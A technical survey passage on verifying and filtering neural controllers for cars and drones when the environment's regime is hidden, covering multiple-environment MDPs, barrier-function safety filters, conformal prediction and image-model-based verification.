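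Often no policy comes close to certain success, and the engineer wants to know the highest probability of success that one policy can guarantee in every environment. Raskin and Sankur showed that deciding whether a policy can guarantee a given probability is NP-hard, even with two environments and no cycles. In 2025, Chatterjee and colleagues gave an algorithm that approximates the highest probability to any precision but uses double exponential space. Bordais and Raskin have since reduced this to exponential space. Polynomial space is enough if the input gives the probabilities in unary, where a number's length equals its value. Unary is practical for simple fractions such as 3/10 but not for probabilities such as one in a billion.

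These results are much better than those for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which any part of the state can be hidden and can keep changing:

| Can some policy reach the target… | Multiple-environment MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| with probability as close to 1 as we like? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| with roughly a given probability? | exponential space | undecidable |

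A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case of it. Multiple-environment MDPs avoid undecidability because the hidden environment never changes, so an environment that has been ruled out stays ruled out.

### Memory and random choices

A policy may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct a model with 2n environments and about 4n states in which every successful policy needs at least 2ⁿ memory states. A run starts with n random events, each of which rules out one environment. The policy then gets n guesses at the environment, and n environments are still possible, so it must guess each of them once. It therefore has to remember exactly which ones remain, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities. With 20 environments, the policy needs at least 1,024 memory states.

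The work of checking a policy grows only polynomially with the policy's size, but a policy that succeeds may have to be very large, so checking it can still take a long time. Requiring a policy with no memory makes the problem NP-complete: finding the policy is hard, although checking a candidate in each environment is easy.

Policies do not need random choices to succeed almost surely or limit-surely, which suits neural controllers because they are usually deterministic. Random choices can help when the required probability of success is lower. In an example by Raskin and Sankur, the policy must choose between an action that succeeds only in environment 1 and an action that succeeds only in environment 2, with no evidence about which environment is active. Always choosing the same action fails in one environment, whereas choosing between them with equal probability succeeds half the time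 in both. This is the best possible guarantee when the environments produce identical observations, but it is too weak for safety-critical systems such as a car's brakes.

### Experiments on finding policies

Van der Vegt and colleagues built a prototype, PAGE, that searches for policies that reach a target almost surely. It treats the search as a game against an opponent who can pick any environment that the evidence has not ruled out. PAGE explores only part of this game at a time. It can reuse its results because a policy that succeeds from some state for a given set of environments also succeeds for any subset of them.

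They compared PAGE with two methods designed for POMDPs. A belief-based method tracks the probability of each hidden state, while a SAT-based method uses a logic solver to search for larger and larger policies. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory. With its default settings, PAGE gave these results on tasks that have a solution:

| Task | Environments | States | PAGE | Belief-based | SAT-based |
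|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a road, car's starting position unknown | 10 | 1,200 | 0.2 s | 22.7 s | 1.4 s |
| | 99 | 4,000 | 6.1 s | out of time | out of time |
| Catch a ghost whose rules of movement are unknown | 256 | 14,641 | 65.3 s | 16.2 s | out of time |
| Cross a grid with a hidden hole | 39 | 152 | 1.6 s | 12.6 s | 121.3 s |
| | 79 | 192 | out of memory | out of memory | out of time |
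| The construction that needs 2ⁿ memory states | 20 | 43 | 197.6 s | 217.6 s | out of time |
| | 24 | 51 | out of memory | out of memory | out of time |

PAGE was usually the fastest, except on the ghost task. The number of states was a poor predictor of difficulty. PAGE handled 4,000 states and 99 environments in seconds but ran out of memory on a model with 51 states and 24 environments, because the evidence in that model can narrow the possible environments to so many different sets.

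The search order also mattered. By default, PAGE first explores situations in which many environments are still possible. When it started with the smallest sets of possible environments instead, it solved the hidden-hole task with 199 possible positions in 6.4 seconds.

If PAGE finds a policy, that policy works in every environment, but PAGE may fail to find one that exists. The opponent in the game can change the environment at every step, whereas the real environment stays fixed. In the example with actions a and b, the opponent can pick environment 2 whenever the policy tries a and environment 1 whenever it tries b, so the policy never reaches the target. PAGE would therefore find no policy, although alternating between the actions works in both real environments. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that this mistake cannot happen in models without cycles.

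### An average over environments or a guarantee for each

Van der Vegt and colleagues describe multiple-environment MDPs as a special case of POMDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues disagree because a POMDP has known probabilities for its hidden starting state, while they want a guarantee for the worst environment without assigning probabilities to the environments.

Bordais and Raskin studied how the two approaches are related. With a prior, each environment has a known probability, and a policy's value is its average probability of success. In what they call the universal semantics, its value is its probability of success in the worst environment.

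An average can hide serious failures in one regime, as it did when bright and dark images were pooled for the taxiing aircraft. The two approaches agree only about perfect success. If the average is 100%, the policy succeeds with probability 1 in every environment that the prior does not exclude, and if the average can get arbitrarily close to 100%, success is limit-sure.

In the three-card deck with two types, the policy with the best average win rate differs from the one with the best worst-case win rate. The player draws once, and the prior probability that type 2 has two copies is 3/4. Drawing a 2 raises this probability to 6/7, and drawing a 1 lowers it to 3/5, which is still more than half. The policy with the best average therefore names type 2 whichever card is drawn. It wins 75% of all games but never wins when type 1 has two copies. Naming the type that was drawn wins only 2/3 of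 games on average, but it has that same win rate in both environments.

Training can produce the same effect. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of simulated regimes usually maximises the average score, so a network trained mostly on dry roads may learn to ignore weak evidence of ice. The average score would not reveal this, but checking each regime's chain separately would.

Bordais and Raskin prove that the best worst-case value equals the minimum, over all priors, of the best average value. In the one-draw game, if type 2 has two copies with prior probability x, the best average is the largest of x, 1 − x and 2/3. Its minimum is 2/3, for example at x = ½, so 2/3 is also the highest probability that a policy can guarantee in both environments.

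Their algorithm for the worst case uses this result. It approximates the best average for each prior in a fine grid and takes the lowest value. A small change in the prior can change the best average by no more than the same amount, so no prior between the grid points can have a much lower value. For each prior, the algorithm updates the probability of every environment as evidence arrives and drops any environment whose probability has become negligible. This keeps the calculation finite but introduces a small error, which the algorithm can control.

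### Applying the results to a learned controller

None of the tasks in the PAGE experiments involves a neural network. To check a neural network in this way, the engineer has to reduce the network and the physical system to a finite model. On a grid of states, a network without memory is a table that gives one action per cell, so m = 1. A controller that stores one of five regime labels, like the one in the racing car of Ivanov and colleagues, has m = 5. With 100 distances and 50 speeds, each chain has at most 25,000 states. A recurrent network with 32 neurons stores 32 real numbers, so the engineer would also have to group their possible values into a finite number of memory states.

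If the engineer represents each grid cell by its centre, the result applies only to the rounded system, as with Bak and Tran's safety proof for ACAS Xu. To cover the original system, the engineer has to include every move possible from anywhere in a cell, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for VerticalCAS. This causes the same loss of precision. Each chain then becomes an MDP in which an opponent picks among those moves, and the lowest probability of success can still be calculated in polynomial time.

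Giving each regime its own requirement causes no difficulty when checking a policy. Results on finding a policy mostly assume one shared objective, but Raskin and Sankur note that the problem with a different target in each environment reduces to the version with a shared target. The reduction adds a "success" state and, in each environment, sends a run there as soon as it reaches that environment's target.

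This gives the policy extra information, but no advantage. A run that passes through the dry-road target without ending shows that the road is not dry, but the policy could have acted as if the road were icy from then on anyway, because on a dry road the run would already have succeeded. The same construction works for safety, with a "failure" state for runs that break that environment's requirement. It does not work for objectives that no finite part of a run can settle, such as returning to the middle of the lane again and again. For those, Chatterjee and colleagues, like Bordais and Raskin, assume the same objective in all environments.

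A road with patches of ice violates the assumption that the environment never changes. Bordais and Raskin can still handle POMDPs in which the policy, once it knows the exact state, never becomes uncertain again. They also require that the policy can see whether it has succeeded, and their reduction can make the model exponentially larger. A car that moves from one known surface to another at a mapped position meets the first condition. A road that can turn icy with no immediate sign does not, because a policy that knew the road was dry a second ago may not know whether it still is. The engineer then has a general POMDP, for which no algorithm can find good policies in every case.

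An engineer can still check a given policy when the regime changes by adding the regime to each state of the chain and letting an opponent switch it. If there is a dwell time, a counter enforces it. The resulting model is again an MDP, with at most n·m·k states for each value of the counter, and a standard algorithm can calculate the opponent's best result in polynomial time. This calculation is too pessimistic if the regime is fixed. On a patchy road it gives a valid guarantee, although the opponent may switch to ice at worse moments than would occur on any real road.

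## Tracking the possible regimes while the system runs

Finding one policy in advance that works in every regime can take exponential time. An engineer can instead keep the trained network and add a filter that checks each command while the car is driving. The filter stores the plausible set, which contains every regime that the observations have not ruled out. At each control step, it

1. compares the latest measurement with what each regime in the set could have produced,
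2. removes the regimes that could not have produced it,
3. finds the commands that are safe in all the remaining regimes,
4. applies the one closest to the network's command, or a fallback if there is none.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres from the obstacle, with a wheel-slip sensor whose error is at most 0.3. The plausible set starts as {dry, ice}. The network commands braking at 5 m/s², and the filter reduces this to 2 m/s² because of the ice clause. Braking at 2 m/s² on ice would give a reading of at least 0.7. The sensor reads 0.1, so the filter removes ice from the set and lets the network brake at 5 m/s². With the less accurate sensor, whose error can reach 0.6, the readings might never rule out ice, and the filter would keep limiting braking to 2 m/s².

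### What the engineer has to prove beforehand

The loop guarantees safety only if the filter never removes the true regime. For a regime that never changes, this follows from correct models and error limits, as with the set-valued observers of Khajenejad and Yong. If the regime can change, the filter also has to restore regimes it has removed. On a road that can turn icy anywhere, it must add ice back after every step, however many dry readings came before. A minimum dwell time helps a little. If every dry stretch lasts at least 3 seconds, then once a reading rules out ice, the filter can leave it out until 3 seconds after the last reading that proved ice.

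The engineer also has to prove that a common safe command exists at every step, for every plausible set that can occur. Without that proof, the fallback has to be safe from every state in which the filter can call it, in every regime still in the set. Such a fallback can exist even when no command passes the filter's test, because these tests are usually stricter than necessary.

### Barrier functions, with one constraint per regime

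A control barrier function h turns "safe" into an inequality that the filter can check for a single command. The safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0. For some constant α, greater than 0 and at most 1, every safe state must have at least one command u with

h(F(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x),

where F(x, u) is the next state. If the controller satisfies this inequality at every step, h is at least (1 − α)ᵏ times its starting value after k steps, so it never becomes negative. A small α makes the system approach the edge of the safe set gradually, while α = 1 lets it get there in one step.

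The next state depends on the regime, so the filter imposes one inequality for each regime in the plausible set. This doesn't ensure that one command will satisfy them all later. On a dry road, a natural choice for h is d − v²/16, the distance left if the car braked with a deceleration of 8 from now on. The ice clause is u ≤ 2.

Suppose α = 0.2, the system takes ten steps a second and uses the less accurate slip sensor, and the readings never determine which surface the car is on. The car is 20 metres away at 10 m/s, and the network commands it to coast. The filter permits this until the car is 11 metres away. At the next three steps, the dry constraint requires braking of at least 0.4, 1.8 and 2.9 m/s², and the third value violates the ice clause. Each command was acceptable when the filter allowed it, but the dry constraint relied on hard braking later, which the ice clause forbids.

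The solution is to use h = d − v²/4, the distance left over if the car brakes at 2 m/s², while both surfaces are possible. Braking at that rate keeps h constant, so once the car is in the safe set, there is always a command that is safe on both surfaces. At 10 m/s, the car must be at least 25 metres away to be in this set. When the filter rules out ice permanently, it can switch to d − v²/16, which is never smaller. If ice can return at any moment, the filter has to keep the stricter version on dry road too.

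### A filter that looks back over recent errors

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) removes regimes by comparing their errors with each other, rather than with a fixed limit that the engineer would have to trust. Its filter has a bank of models, each with different values for quantities such as wind and payload. At every step, each model predicts the current state from the previous state and command. The filter adds up each model's squared prediction errors over the last W steps and keeps every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest. It then applies the command closest to the original controller's among those that satisfy the barrier inequality for all the remaining models.

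The filter keeps only the best-fitting model when η is 0 and the whole bank when η is large enough. It always keeps the best-fitting model, so the set is never empty, even when every model in the bank is wrong.

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a system that starts safely stays safe if four conditions hold at every step:

- the bank contains a model that, for every command, predicts a barrier value no higher than the true one,
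- η is large enough to retain that model,
- some command satisfies all the constraints,
- a change of regime does not by itself break the condition at the state just reached (this matters only when a command takes more than one step to affect h).

The first condition does not require the exact regime to be in the bank, since a more pessimistic model can stand in for it. The second is harder to meet because the required tolerance is unknown while the system is running. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose theirs by experiment. The only tolerance certain to be large enough is one that keeps the whole bank.

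Tracking is hardest just after the surface changes. Suppose W is 5, the wrong surface model adds an error e at every step, and the right one adds nothing. After j steps on ice, the dry model's total is j·e and the ice model's is (5 − j)·e. With η = 0, the filter keeps using the dry model until the third step on ice. To have the ice model in the set from the first step, η must be at least 5e, but then the ice model never leaves the set on dry road. The filter can either keep the ice model in the set all the time or leave it out briefly whenever ice begins, for about 0.06 seconds at 50 steps a second.

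In simulation, a short lapse did no harm. A quadrotor had to fly through five gates, each 0.84 metres wide, while the sidewind reversed three times without warning and an unknown payload made the quadrotor 30% heavier. The filter used 11,341 models and a window of 0.1 seconds.

| Filter | Safe runs | Safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Look-back filter | 100% | 100% |
| Filter given the true conditions | 100% | 100% |
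| Three adaptive filters | 62–88% | 62–88% |
| Robust filter for a fixed worst case | 100% | 0% |
| Filter with one fixed model | 46% | 0% |

The robust filter was safe only because it flew the quadrotor out of the arena within 0.35 seconds. With 26 runs per method, a method that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also favours the look-back filter, because its bank included the payload while the three adaptive filters modelled only an extra force. Raising the tolerance η from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 cm to 26.7 cm, measured on the original course and on randomly altered ones.

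On a real quadrotor flying past an obstacle in a fan's wind, the filter kept the barrier value non-negative in all eight flights, whereas with a fixed model it became negative in six of eight. A small race car drifted for six laps on slippery plastic tyres with the filter's model and crashed with a fixed one. All these hardware runs used η = 0, so the theorem covers them only if the best-fitting model was also pessimistic enough at every step. When no command satisfies the constraints, the filter applies the original controller's command, which is not a safe fallback. Every collision by the adaptive filters in the simulation followed such a switch to the original controller.

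### Monitors for states that the sensors cannot see

Sometimes a dangerous state produces the same readings as a harmless one, and an engineer knows only how likely each is. A hidden Markov model describes this situation as a system that moves between hidden states with known probabilities and produces an observation in each state. A monitor raises an alarm when the probability of danger, given all the observations so far, exceeds a threshold.

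*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (Van der Maas and Junges, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can be on dry road, on ice or off the road. The sensor recognises dry road but reads "icy" in both other states. From dry road, the car moves onto ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it returns to dry road with probability 0.5, stays on ice with probability 0.25 and leaves the road with probability 0.25. Once off the road, it stays there.

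After one dry and one icy reading, the car is off the road with probability 0.1. After a second icy reading, the probability is

(0.1 + 0.9·0.25) / (0.1 + 0.9·0.25 + 0.9·0.25) = 13/22, or about 0.59.

With a threshold of 0.25, the correct monitor therefore raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row. It needs only a few memory states and does no probability calculations while the car is driving.

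For larger models, van der Maas and Junges learn the monitor automatically. The learning algorithm sends observation sequences to a program, which calculates their risk to determine whether they are dangerous. Once the algorithm has a candidate monitor, a verifier searches all sequences up to a fixed length for missed or false alarms. The verifier returns any mistake to the learning algorithm, and the process ends when it finds none. The verifier treats the search as a planning problem, which avoids listing the sequences one by one. The planner chooses each observation without seeing the hidden state, and its goal is to push the risk past the threshold without triggering an alarm.

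Checking a monitor is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The prototype nevertheless verified monitors on models with up to 10²² possible sequences. When the same learner used 100,000 random samples per check instead of a verifier, its monitors missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. Verification took much longer for longer sequences. For a monitor of the three-state car, the check for false alarms took under a second for sequences of up to 10 observations and 21 minutes for sequences of up to 25.

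The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. An alarm that the car has probably left the road comes too late, so a monitor that triggers a fallback should measure the probability of danger in the next few steps. Some of the benchmarks define risk this way.

### A simple controller that takes over

In the simplex architecture, a complex controller such as a neural network normally drives the system, with a simple verified controller as backup. Let B be the set of states from which the engineer has proved the simple controller safe for unlimited time. The network may act only if every state the system could reach before the next check is in B. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Safety follows by induction, because the system is still in B at each check and the simple controller can keep it safe from there.

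For the braking car, the simple controller can brake at a constant 2 m/s², which satisfies both surface requirements whenever d ≥ v²/4, so the switching rule needs no estimate of the surface. At 10 m/s, the network may coast for another tenth of a second if the obstacle is at least 26 metres away. If the checks are half a second apart, the minimum distance rises to 30 metres.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues tested a different rule on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, in *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*. Every 0.2 seconds, a reachability tool computes a region containing every position the robot could reach over the next ten steps under its neural network. If that region overlaps an obstacle, a backup controller steers the robot around the obstacle, and the network resumes control once the region computed for it is clear. The robot got past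 single and multiple obstacles. Looking 30 steps ahead instead of 10 increased the backup's share of the driving time from 27% to 32%, and a longer calculation may not finish within 0.2 seconds.

This rule checks whether the network is about to hit something, but not whether the backup can still avoid it. Yang and his co-authors assume that it can, so the experiment demonstrates fast checking but does not provide the main proof that a simplex system needs. They also point out that the backup could leave the robot in a state from which the network cannot recover.

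### Correcting the observation instead of the command

A filter can also act on the network's input. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two approaches for delivery drones that rely on satellite navigation. The hidden regime is signal quality, which buildings or deliberate interference can degrade. At full degradation, reported positions can be wrong by 60 metres along each axis and speeds by 2 m/s. The simulated errors always made the traffic look safer than it was.

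Both filters assume a maximum level of degradation and estimate the most dangerous traffic consistent with the reports. The action filter then checks whether the network's chosen action (slow down, hold speed or accelerate) satisfies a barrier inequality. The observation filter instead gives the network the worst-case estimate as input and accepts the resulting action without checking it. Each simulated episode had about 65 drones, and any approach within 100 metres counted as a near mid-air collision.

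The action filter made almost no difference. These results are for the observation filter, with an assumed maximum of 70% degradation:

| Actual degradation | Near collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

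With a perfect signal, the filter appears to increase near collisions, from about two to eight. Each setting had only 100 episodes, so the increase could be partly chance. Assuming only 10% degradation gave too little protection, and assuming 100% caused false alarms when the signal was good.

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to time horizons. The barrier inequality covers one second, while the network has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, so overriding single commands disrupts its manoeuvres. This is plausible, but the experiment used one hand-written barrier function and only three possible commands. Zongo and Wei note that filters whose barrier function was trained together with the policy have worked well elsewhere.

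The formula for the most dangerous positions can also wrongly move the drones past each other, because it shifts each one up to 42 metres towards the other along each axis, however close they are. Two drones that appear 20 metres apart from east to west end up 64 metres apart in the calculation, although the worst case in that direction is a separation of zero.

Only the action filter can provide a safety proof that does not depend on the network. Such a proof would require errors to stay within the assumed limit and a permitted command to exist at every step. It would also have to account for the other drones changing speed, which the filter's one-second prediction does not. The observation filter performed far better, but its safety depends entirely on how the network responds to the corrected observations.

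### A budget for failures

When sensor noise has no hard limit, a filter cannot be certain of keeping the true regime. The engineer can still bound the probability of failure. Let E be the event that the filter excludes the true regime at some point in a run, and F the event that the run fails. Every failed run belongs either to E or to its complement, so

P(F) = P(F and E) + P(F and not E) ≤ P(E) + P(F | not E).

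The probability of failure is therefore at most the probability that the filter excludes the true regime plus the probability of failure when it doesn't. If the filter excludes ice in 0.5% of icy runs, and the car fails in 0.1% of the icy runs in which ice stays in the set, it fails in at most 0.6% of icy runs. If the engineer has proved that the car cannot fail in any run in which the true regime stays in the set, the second term is zero.

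If the filter never removes a regime, the first term is zero, but every command then has to be safe in all regimes. When the regimes require different commands, the limits on identification still apply.

The first term covers the whole run. A car that makes ten decisions a second for ten seconds makes 100 decisions. If the filter has a 5% chance of excluding the true regime at each decision, adding the chances gives a bound of 500%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total at or below 1% by this method, the chance at each decision must be at most one in 10,000.

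### Conformal prediction and its trap

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the filter's threshold from data. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses in control. The engineer records K calibration runs and gives each a score, such as the largest difference during the run between the measured wheel slip and the value predicted for the true surface. The threshold C is the p-th smallest score, where

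p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

A new run then has a score of at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the others and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores. It is therefore among the p smallest with probability p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. Because each score covers a whole run, the engineer doesn't have to add up the chances of exceeding the bound at each of 100 steps.

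The guarantee is an average over all runs, including the choice of calibration runs, so it can hold even if one regime is almost never covered. Suppose 950 of 999 calibration runs were on dry road and 49 on ice, and every icy score was higher than every dry one because slip on ice is harder to predict. For 95% coverage, p is 950, so C is the highest dry score. The filter then keeps the true regime in nearly every dry run but excludes it in nearly every icy one. Overall coverage is still about 95%, but coverage on ice is close to 0%, which makes the failure budget for ice useless.

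Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that, on skin lesion images, coverage was too low for melanoma and too high for ordinary moles, although the overall guarantee held. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes the same tendency to favour common classes over rare ones.

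### A separate threshold for each regime

The remedy is to calculate a threshold C_q for each regime q from calibration runs in that regime alone. The car doesn't need to know its regime to use these thresholds because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the method tests every possible label against the calibration data for that label. The filter checks whether the current readings fit ice as well as readings from past icy runs did, does the same for dry road, and keeps each surface that passes. If the car is on ice, ice stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.

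This approach needs more data. Lindemann and colleagues show that a finite threshold requires K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, and each regime must now meet this condition separately.

| Coverage required on ice | Icy runs needed | Total runs, if 5% are icy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 380 |
| 99% | 99 | 1,980 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 19,980 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | about 20 million |

An engineer can collect icy runs on a test track instead of waiting for winter, provided that the ice there is representative, but hospitals have to wait for patients with rare diseases.

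These are minimum numbers, and a small calibration set can by chance give a threshold that is too low. With 19 icy runs, the threshold has a 13.5% chance of covering less than 90% of future icy runs. To be 99% confident of at least 95% coverage, the engineer needs 90 icy runs and must use the highest score as the threshold. With a simpler formula given by Lindemann and colleagues, the engineer would need about 960.

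Splitting the data into more regimes increases this variation, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), group sizes ranged from 32 to 355. With a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 5 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.6 for the largest.

Sometimes nobody recorded the surface during the calibration runs. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to unobserved groups, using the probability that each run belongs to each group. Its guarantee assumes that these probabilities are known, but an engineer would usually have to estimate them.

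### When the road differs from the calibration data

Separate thresholds protect against changes in how often each regime occurs. If a hard winter makes ice more common, the coverage on ice stays the same. But if the ice is wetter than it was on the test track, the guarantee no longer applies. The filter can also cause a shift, because it changes how the car brakes and therefore what the slip sensor measures. The engineer can account for this by holding the thresholds fixed and counting how often the complete system excludes the true regime in a new set of runs.

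Lindemann and colleagues describe three ways to handle a shift, including a robust method and a weighted method. The robust method assumes a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one. For example, if their total variation distance is at most 0.03, a threshold with 99% coverage before the shift still has at least 96% afterwards. For a large shift, the threshold can become infinite, so the filter never removes the regime. The weighted method avoids such overly conservative thresholds, but the engineer must know how much more or less likely each input has become, and the relation between inputs and outputs must not have changed.

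The adaptive method makes no assumption about the shift and adjusts the threshold after every error. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses it to decide when a learned backup policy should take over. The filter predicts how safe the next state will be and counts an error if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin. It aims for an error rate of 20%. Each error lowers its working error rate by 4 percentage points, and each correct prediction raises it by 1. Starting from 20%, five errors in a row are enough to force a switch to the backup.

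The guarantee covers only the long-run average. With these settings, the error rate over T steps is within 17/T of the 20% target. That is about 3 percentage points after 600 steps, but over the first 20 steps the bound allows any error rate. An average over time can also hide errors in a rare regime, because they may all occur on ice. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they do not certify the backup policy.

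They tested the filter on a simulated car that navigates from camera images. The learned safety function rated 140 of 1,000 steps as unsafe with a fixed threshold and 36 with the adaptive filter. The car reached about the same number of goals per run in both cases, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 1.20 with the adaptive filter, but it reached 5.92 without any filter. The safety ratings come from the filter's own learned function, so they are weaker evidence than a count of collisions.

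A filter of this kind works on a compressed summary of each image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same summary, so the filter has to treat them alike. For example, if the compression discards the glare that distinguishes ice from dry road, the filter cannot tell the two surfaces apart, even though the camera recorded the difference. Of three designs compared in that work, the one with a separate encoder trained for safety confused the fewest safe and unsafe states, blocked the fewest safe actions, and reached the most goals.

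## What a proof assumes about sensors and the list of regimes

A proof about a controller that drives from camera images needs a mathematical description of the images each state can produce. The racing car's LiDAR distances can be calculated from the positions of the car and the walls, but no such formula gives the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image of an icy road. Letting every pixel vary freely would cover all possible images, but it would also allow a picture of an empty road at any distance from the obstacle, and nobody could then prove the controller safe. The verifier therefore needs a smaller set of images, and the proof depends on how well that set matches what the real camera produces.

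### Joining an image generator to the controller

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the images with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. They trained it on greyscale images of 80 by 64 pixels from the driving simulator CARLA, using codes of eight numbers. If D is the decoder and F the steering network, the combined network

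H(z) = F(D(z))

turns a code z into a steering command. Alpha-beta-CROWN can then check a network with 8 inputs instead of 5,120.

The verifier also needs a region of codes to check. For each range of steering commands, Parameshwaran and Wang take the codes of matching images, keep those within two standard deviations of the mean, and form the smallest convex region that contains them. A typical property is that H(z) ≥ 0 for every z in the positive-command region.

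On clean images, both steering networks passed all five properties, each in under a second. Checking two of the properties directly on pixel values took 3 to 5 seconds. To allow for changes in lighting, the autoencoder was retrained on images with altered brightness. One network then failed a property when brightness varied by 20% either way. The other passed every property up to 40% but failed two at 50%, including one of the two safety properties.

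These proofs cover only images that the decoder generates from the chosen region. Parameshwaran and Wang conclude that checking H is equivalent to checking F on the camera images, but their argument establishes this only for decoded images. To extend it to camera images, they assume that replacing a camera image with its reconstruction changes the command by at most ε, and they aim for an ε of about 1% of the command. Even then, a command of 0 for the reconstruction could be slightly negative for the real image, so the engineer should prove H(z) ≥ ε. The proof may not hold for a real image if the decoder leaves out something that F reacts to, or if the image's code is outside the region. The proof also covers only single commands, so it doesn't show that the car stays on the road.

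### What "indicates a right turn" means

One of their safety rules requires the network to steer right if the image indicates a right turn. An image counts as indicating a right turn if its code lies in the region for right turns. That region is defined starting from images on which the network itself steers right, so the rule is almost true by definition. The network could still break it, because the region also contains codes between those of the sampled images, and the network might not steer right on these.

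Suppose the data include 100 images of right-hand bends, and the network wrongly steers left on ten of them. Under this definition, those ten images help define the region for left turns. The verifier could then prove both the right-turn rule and the left-turn rule, even though the car steers the wrong way at one in ten of these right-hand bends.

Elsewhere, the same paper labels each image with the command the simulator's autopilot gave. With those labels, the ten images stay in the right-turn set, and the check fails if the decoder reproduces them well enough. The rule then means the network turns the same way as the autopilot, which is worth proving if the autopilot is reliable. But the autoencoder still determines where the region lies. A code halfway between two right-turn images might decode to a blur that no driver would recognise, and retraining the autoencoder can change what the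 rule means without changing its wording.

An engineer can avoid this by writing the guard in terms of the physical state, for example "if the map shows a right-hand bend within 20 metres". The image model then only has to supply the images for those states and no longer determines when the rule applies.

### Generating images from the physical state

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a network g(s, z) that renders an image from the physical state s and an environmental condition z. In its emergency-braking example, s includes the distance to a stationary obstacle, and z is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. Earlier studies used generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose images vary with random inputs that have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of those inputs does not correspond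 to any stated range of conditions. With the sun's altitude as an input, an engineer could write one clause for a low sun and another for a high sun, and verify each over its own range.

The researchers recorded 240 simulated drives, totalling 13,056 frames, and trained the model on 150 of those drives. The model is small, with about 29,000 parameters, and uses only operations that verifiers can bound. In the closed loop, a perception network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance 20 times a second, and another network sets the brakes based on that estimate and the true speed. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states, up to 60 metres and 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. They first used random simulation to look for crashes in each cell, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe with forward and backward reachability. A proved cell is safe at every sun altitude, even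 if the altitude changes at every step.

| Image model and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells in the last row. Most of the crashes are unavoidable, because even full braking, at 7.93 m/s², cannot stop the car in time when it begins in nearly a third of the starting states.

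For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. Its distance estimates are wrong by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for a network of the original design and size. The proofs therefore apply to a less accurate system than the one the benchmark specifies. The proofs also do not account for all the rounding errors in the bound calculations.

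On frames it had not seen, the colour model scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while the earlier GAN scored 0.49. The proof instead requires that, at every state the car visits, the real image leads to a command that the controller could also give for some image from g at that state. Every real run is then also a run of the modelled system, because an image affects the car only through the command. A blurred image can therefore meet this condition, and a nearly perfect one can violate it if it lacks the single detail that the controller reacts to.

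An engineer can test the condition on recorded frames, but the test covers only those frames. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera, and all their driving frames come from one simulated town. Fog or a dirty lens could invalidate the proof because neither corresponds to any altitude of the sun.

### Bounding the estimation error

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the controller π receives the true state x plus an error e, without modelling images. They also assume that each component of e stays within a known limit and that e can take its worst value at every moment.

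Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure state, counted as negative inside the failure set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes V(x, t), the smallest value of l that the worst errors can cause between time t and the end of the run. At the end, V equals l. The computation then works backwards in small time steps Δt:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), minₑ V(x + f(x, π(x + e))·Δt, t + Δt) }.

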